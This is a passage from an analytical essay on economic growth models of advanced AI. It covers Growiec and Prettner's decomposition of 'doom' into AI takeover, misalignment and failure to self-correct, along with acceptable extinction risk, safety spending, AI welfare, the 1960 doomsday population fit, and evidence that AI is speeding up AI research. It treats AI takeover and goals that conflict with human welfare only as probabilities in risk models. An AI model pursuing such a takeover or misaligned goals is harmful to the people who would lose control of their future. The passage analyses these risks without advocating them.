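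Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objects that the calculation may be correct but is almost irrelevant to policy, because it omits nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom doesn't present the focus on existing people as a complete moral view, and leaves future generations to later work. Even people alive today may care more about their children's survival than about living for centuries themselves.

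### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner reach a far stricter conclusion than Jones or Bostrom. They divide the future according to four questions: whether AI becomes able to do all valuable work, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals conflict with human welfare, and whether it can correct its own goals if they later turn out to be wrong. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of arrival, takeover, misalignment and an inability to self-correct, then

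probability of doom = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a 19% chance of "doom", which includes permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction. The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers AI that becomes misaligned later. If AI does not take over, people survive and growth is slower. The best outcome, "cornucopia", requires both an AI takeover and AI whose goals stay compatible with human welfare.

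Their baseline assumes 30% growth after a takeover, compared with 1.75% otherwise, a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5. A planner should then accept

- an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, or
- certain extinction, if it comes no sooner than 196 years after the takeover.

If the danger instead keeps rising with consumption, the planner should accept no such AI in the main version of that case. With logarithmic utility, the limit on the immediate risk rises from 0.28% to 45%.

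Risk aversion explains only part of why the acceptable risk is so low. The result also depends heavily on the consumption level at which life has zero value. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Replacing 430 with six and keeping the rest of their baseline raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

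Growiec and Prettner also say that more patient people would accept more immediate risk. This is true with logarithmic utility, where the benefits of growth keep increasing. But in their results for risk aversion of 1.5, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

### What safety is worth

Growiec and Prettner's finding on spending is less sensitive to the zero point. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life would lower this only to about 80%. Even with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later because the AI can't correct its goals, the planner would give up at least a tenth of consumption. Growiec and Prettner contrast this with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million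 on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal".

These percentages are the most that eliminating the risk entirely would be worth, but real spending might reduce it only slightly. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes this into account. It starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. It then assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk.

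With those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The average across simulations with varied assumptions is over 8%, and spending at least 1% is justified in most cases. These results include only the welfare of people alive now. Spending nothing is best in some cases, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

Counting only existing people can support both taking a large risk and spending heavily to reduce it. Bostrom's 97% threshold comes from comparing launching now with never launching, whereas Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks what a safer version is worth.

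### Catch-up growth in poorer countries

In the calculations so far, everyone gets richer at the same time. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates what poorer countries lose if the benefits of AI reach them later.

In the central scenario, AI raises growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. The same boost reaches poorer countries ten years later, because they have lower wages, less capital and less reliable infrastructure. The income gap widens while growth is accelerating, even though the delay is fixed. Once the full boost has reached everyone, poorer countries have lost ten years of an extra 16 percentage points of growth, which leaves their incomes at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

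The calculation covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, who start with an average income of $4,200. Over 25 years, the lost income has a present value of $1.2 quadrillion, about 11 times the world's current annual output. Shortening the delay by one year is worth $42.6 trillion in income.

Coefficient Giving also equates this with saving 115 million lives. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, explains the conversion. It uses logarithmic utility, so a 1% rise in income has the same value for a rich person as for a poor one. Raising one person's income by 1% for one year counts as 500 of Coefficient Giving's accounting dollars, and saving a life counts as 3.3 million. The welfare calculation doesn't discount the future.

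The choice of utility function matters here too. By year 25, incomes are about $22,000 with the delay and $108,000 without it. If welfare were 7 − 1/c, with c equal to 1 at today's $4,200, that gap would be worth about a tenth as much as with logarithmic utility, because most of it arises after people have escaped poverty.

The result also depends on machines taking over nearly all work, including physical work. If they take over only half of the work people now do, the welfare loss from the delay falls by 63%. Latham-Proença calls the central estimate "too fragile for a literal bet" but argues that the stakes remain enormous.

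In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rasmus Andersen objects that many countries never fully caught up in the past. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. Latham-Proença accepts that assuming full catch-up is probably too optimistic, but replies that dropping the assumption would strengthen the case for helping poorer countries. The overall gap would be larger without full catch-up, but if these countries eventually get a smaller boost, getting it a year earlier is also worth less. Policies that raise the final level of automation could then matter more than those that shorten the delay.

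### Whether AI systems count

All these calculations leave out the welfare of AI systems. Bostrom considers digital minds with moral status relevant but sets them aside because they are harder to analyse.

The case for counting AI systems' welfare is that if they can suffer or enjoy their existence, being made of silicon seems no reason to ignore them. But nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, and one trained on human writing may describe feelings whether or not it has them.

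In models where the number of AI systems depends on compute, assigning even a small welfare value to each system can outweigh all the effects on people. Suppose each unit of compute in the minimal model runs one AI system, and a year of that system's existence is worth either 0.1 or −0.1, compared with 6 for a person today. The table assumes people own the compute and shows welfare per person alive that year.

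| Run and year | AI systems per person | Human welfare | Combined welfare, AI at 0.1 | Combined welfare, AI at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, year 50 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| a = 2, year 50 | 198 | 12.0 | 31.8 | −7.8 |
| a = 1, year 100 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| a = 2, year 100 | 18,004 | 16.5 | 1,817 | −1,784 |

The faster run is better if AI systems don't count or have slightly good lives, but disastrous if their lives are slightly bad. In year 50, the ranking reverses if each AI system's welfare is below −0.025. By year 100, the threshold is −0.0005, because the number of AI systems grows exponentially while human welfare rises by only about 0.09 a year.

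If AI systems have positive welfare, human extinction can count as only a temporary loss in total welfare. If everyone died in year 50 of the faster run, total welfare would fall by 38%. Compute would keep growing by 10% a year without people, so total welfare would return to its old level within five years. Someone who finds that verdict unacceptable could reject total welfare as the measure, give human survival a value of its own, or deny that AI systems count.

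Using average welfare reverses the verdict. Adding 198 AI systems per person, each with a welfare of 0.1, lowers the average in year 50 to 0.16, although the people are richer than ever and no AI system has a bad life. Counting only the welfare of existing people excludes AI systems created later, just as it excludes future children.

Even with discounting, total AI welfare over all time is infinite if ρ is 2% and the number of AI systems grows by 10% a year. The effective discount rate on AI welfare is then −8%, so each year counts for more than the one before.

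The result also depends on what counts as one AI system. In the earlier example, the same chips could run 116,000 or 116 million AI workers, each a possible mind, depending on how much text each needs to do its work. Some people who think a digital mind could matter also think that running identical copies of it adds no value, so for them AI welfare depends on how many different minds the compute runs.

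## Which assumptions drive the results and what the data can test

Two people who agree on a welfare function can still expect opposite futures if they use different growth equations. The first row of the table is the faster run of the minimal model, where a = 2 and people own equal shares of the compute. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Change to the model | Long-run growth of output | Consumption per head | Human numbers |
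|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% a year | Rises 9% a year | Grow 1% a year |
| Compute is half as productive (a = 1) | 1% | Levels off at about 2.25 | Grow 1% |
| People own no compute | 10% | Stays at 0.8 | Grow 1% |
| People and compute are complements (σ = 0.5) | 1% | Levels off at about 1 | Grow 1% |
| Fixed land accounts for 10% of output | 0.9% | Peaks near 8.5, then slowly falls | Grow 1% |
| Each person can keep at most ten units of compute running | 1% | Levels off at about 17 | Grow 1% |
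| Compute keeps getting more productive, growth exponent 0.5 | Keeps rising, but stays finite | Rises ever faster | Grow 1% |
| The same, growth exponent 1.5 | Infinite in year 40 | Infinite in year 40 | Grow 1% |
| Compute crowds people out | 10% | Rises until nobody is left | Zero in year 67 |

The complements row uses the production function from the section on substitutes and complements. In the two growth-exponent rows, *a* starts at 2 and initially improves by 5% a year. In the last row, every ten units of compute per person lower annual population growth by 0.1 percentage points.

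The human population differs only in the last row, because every other version fixes population growth at 1%. People can't die out in the minimal model whatever the values of *a*, i and d, so its failure to predict extinction is no evidence that extinction is unlikely. The version in the last row also has a flaw, because people who owned the compute would presumably stop adding to it once it threatened them. It makes more sense if someone else owns the compute.

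The assumptions also interact. In the original model, people lose nearly everything if they lose ownership of compute. If people and compute are complements, wages are still about 61% of output in the long run, so ownership matters much less.

### Parameters, thresholds and structure

Changing a parameter often moves only the date of an outcome. If the crowding effect in the last row were ten times weaker, people would die out in year 92 instead of year 67. Removing the effect entirely, which changes the model's structure, lets them survive. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu find that their argument for explosive growth holds even if investment takes a few years to have its full effect, with only a slightly lower growth rate.

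Some parameters have a threshold at which the long-run outcome changes. In the minimal model, growth becomes compute-driven when *a* passes 1.55. But if people and compute are complements with σ = 0.5, there is no such threshold. Making compute ten times as productive then raises eventual consumption per head from about 1 to 1.5, but long-run growth stays at 1%. A modeller who tests many values of *a* without changing the production function could miss that the threshold depends on it.

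The growth exponent has its threshold at 1. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* frames this as whether doubling research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality. Estimates from past research allow for the possibility that it would not, which would put the exponent below 1, but 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that it would. The exponent could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, even if everything else in the model were known precisely.

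### Why early data fit several endings

The version in which each person can keep only ten units of compute running matches the original until year 19, so earlier data can't be used to tell them apart. The crowding version is almost as hard to detect, because by year 20 crowding has reduced the population by only 0.8%, even though the population reaches zero in year 67.

Fitting curves to the early data doesn't solve this. Suppose a quantity rises from 100 to 165 in five years. The curves below all pass through both points. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

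| Years elapsed | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 129 | 128 | 125 |
| 5 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| 10 | 260 | 272 | 469 |
| 12 | 306 | 332 | 1,800 |
| 50 | 972 | 14,841 | infinite since year 12.7 |

Halfway through the measured period, the curves differ by less than 4%, so an ordinary measurement error could make any of them appear to fit the data best. More frequent measurements would help only if they were also precise. By year 12, the hyperbolic curve is more than five times as high as the others. The logistic and exponential curves stay close together for much longer.

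A longer data series helps more, but it can mislead if the process generating the data changes. This problem affected both Roodman's long-run fit and the tests of World3. The best-known example of this problem in population research used almost 2,000 years of data.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They thought the logistic curve suited fruit flies competing for limited food in a milk bottle, but not people, who can communicate and form coalitions. A larger human population might therefore overcome natural hazards better and so grow faster.

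Their best fit was

population = 179 billion / (years left until 2026.87)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of about 2. The decimal date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. The typical error was about 7%. The margin on the date was 5.5 years either way, which covered uncertainty about the parameters but not the possibility that the equation was wrong.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" reported that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking errors were weaker confirmation than they appeared, because all the predictions used the same equation and the data came from before birth rates had fallen in most of the world.

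The table compares the formula with actual population. The actual figures for 1960 and 1980 are Kremer's.

| Year | Population in the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% | 0.9% |

For decades the formula seemed to underestimate world population. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. It fell below the formula's predictions soon afterwards.

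The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction much earlier than population did. By 1980, the formula predicted growth of 2.1% a year, but actual growth had already slipped to 1.8%. Population stayed above the predicted level for about another 15 years only because it had grown faster than the formula predicted before then. Tests of a hyperbolic model should therefore include the growth rate, which can fall below the prediction long before the total does.

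The formula failed because people began having fewer children as they became richer. Alexander (2019) describes this in *1960* as a break in the loop between population and technology. Von Foerster and colleagues had themselves called for birth control to bring the average family to just over two children. Global fertility has since fallen close to the level that keeps population constant.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) expects hyperbolic growth to break down when its time scale approaches a human lifespan, because human generations can't get shorter as growth speeds up. Generation time limits the speed of AI improvement in much the same way.

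The world had roughly 8.3 billion people when the date passed last month. This is an extrapolation from the World Bank's figure of 8.06 billion for mid-2023, assuming 0.9% growth a year.

Yakovenko also shows that the older data only weakly constrained the date. Two other researchers had fitted singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 to data up to 2000, and all three fits worked reasonably well with slightly different exponents. *End of the world in 2026?* gives another acceptable fit with doomsday around 2100.

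His own curve replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The curve matches more than three centuries of data. But if the estimate of 8.3 billion is right, the world's population has already exceeded his maximum, four years before 2030. The United Nations expects growth to continue until the 2080s.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

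AI modellers face a similar problem with a much shorter data series. The models with feedback imply that AI should already be speeding up AI research to some degree, and several groups have tried to measure this.

Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research, although some parts were becoming automated with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code.

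These findings are easy to reconcile if research tasks are complements. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a researcher's time. Doubling the speed of coding would make the whole job only 18% faster, and even instant coding would make it only 43% faster. Google's result is therefore moderately good evidence for bottlenecks at one company in 2026, but much weaker evidence about what will happen when AI can do the other 70% of the job.

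In November, by contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and its rapid releases, which included four Gemini 4 models in five weeks (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He didn't claim that the process ran without people, and a "major factor" need not mean a large overall speed-up. Because he gave no number, his remarks are only slight evidence for models with feedback. Frequent releases are also a poor measure of progress, because a company can divide the same improvement among more models.

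The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from another company, Anthropic, where outside evaluators examined internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

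This is fairly strong evidence against models in which AI contributes nothing to AI research. It is much weaker evidence about the growth exponent, because METR's eight-parameter model also produces rapid progress with an exponent below 1. Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even for people who saw that evidence, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

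In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. She adds that if acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

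The results depend mostly on that condition. If progress stays at twice its old speed, the next two years bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if the speed doubles again every six months, they bring almost 22 years' worth. Both paths start at the same speed, so a single estimate of current speed is consistent with either.

Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. The expected rise is proportionally smaller than the previous one. This is only weak evidence for slowing gains over runaway growth, because people often misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of the research showing this.

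A controlled experiment should be more reliable, since it compares similar tasks done with and without AI. METR (2026) ran one with software developers, but more and more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The sample may therefore be missing the developers who benefit most from AI, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR also had trouble measuring the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once.

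AI progress also varies by type of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that gains remain exponential on some tasks, but that models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. These findings support the task models, in which a few difficult tasks hold back the rest. The evidence is moderately strong for present systems, but it doesn't show that those tasks will stay difficult.

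### Two views of intelligence

The same evidence can therefore support very different models. Toner, Beers and colleagues note in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

Part of the disagreement is about what intelligence means. It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Those goals include building a bridge or launching a spacecraft, which no individual could do by thinking alone.

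On one view, individual human thinking is the main bottleneck to technological progress, so once machines surpass people at enough kinds of thinking, they can improve themselves and growth explodes. I. J. Good and Ray Solomonoff reasoned roughly along these lines. A modeller who holds this view will naturally assume that AI can replace researchers completely and ask whether the growth exponent is above 1.

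On the other view, human thinking is one part of a large network of tools, institutions and energy supplies. Technology has been improving itself for centuries, because each generation of tools helps make the next. Better software then removes only one bottleneck among many, so growth continues at roughly its old pace. François Chollet and Bryan Caplan are closer to this view. The view leads to models with many complementary inputs.

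Robin Hanson doubts that a single AI system will improve itself explosively, but he expects an economy of many AI systems to grow extremely fast, so he doesn't fully belong to either group.

Some historical evidence supports the network view. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, yet technology has changed enormously. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades, but world economic growth slowed from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

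The growth slowdown is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, Jones-style models also predict slower growth when population growth slows. Those models predict an explosion once AI can replace researchers. Decades of superhuman arithmetic don't test that prediction, because a calculator can't replace a researcher.

The divide over takeoff speed partly follows professional training. According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect a fast takeoff, over 3 to 12 months, usually come from mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science and focus on algorithms. Those who expect 5 to 20 years of gradual acceleration are more often economists, who focus on chips and robots. 80,000 Hours also argues that most economists who predict small effects implicitly assume that AI will remain a tool for human workers. If so, their results follow from the production function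 they chose and aren't independent evidence for it.

### Measurements that would separate the models

Measurements of the links between compute, research and people would be more useful than another curve fitted to total output or capability.

| Measurement | Result that favours runaway or compute-driven growth | Result that favours slower or limited growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times of algorithmic efficiency with compute held constant | Each is shorter than the last | Each is longer than the last |
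| What a unit of compute earns without human help | More than enough to replace itself, after consumption | Too little to replace itself |
| Share of research time that goes to tasks AI can't do | Shrinks towards zero | Levels off |
| Wages for work that AI can't do | Fall behind output | Keep pace with output |
| Land and energy prices as AI multiplies | Stay roughly stable | Rise steeply |
| How long chip factories and data centres can run without people | Keeps increasing | Stays short |

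None of these would show how people fare, so researchers would also need to track how much of the income from compute reaches ordinary households and whether competition for land and energy affects births and deaths. The effect on births and deaths may be tiny at first, as in the crowding example, so population totals alone would give poor warning.

The first measurement would be the most direct test of the growth exponent, but developers rarely hold compute constant. If compute grows 2.6-fold every year and AI labour grows 6.8-fold, the two rise in a fixed relation, and researchers cannot determine statistically which one caused the progress. They would need a period in which one changed without the other. This could happen if AI researchers kept improving during a chip shortage, or if a developer froze the compute of one research team.
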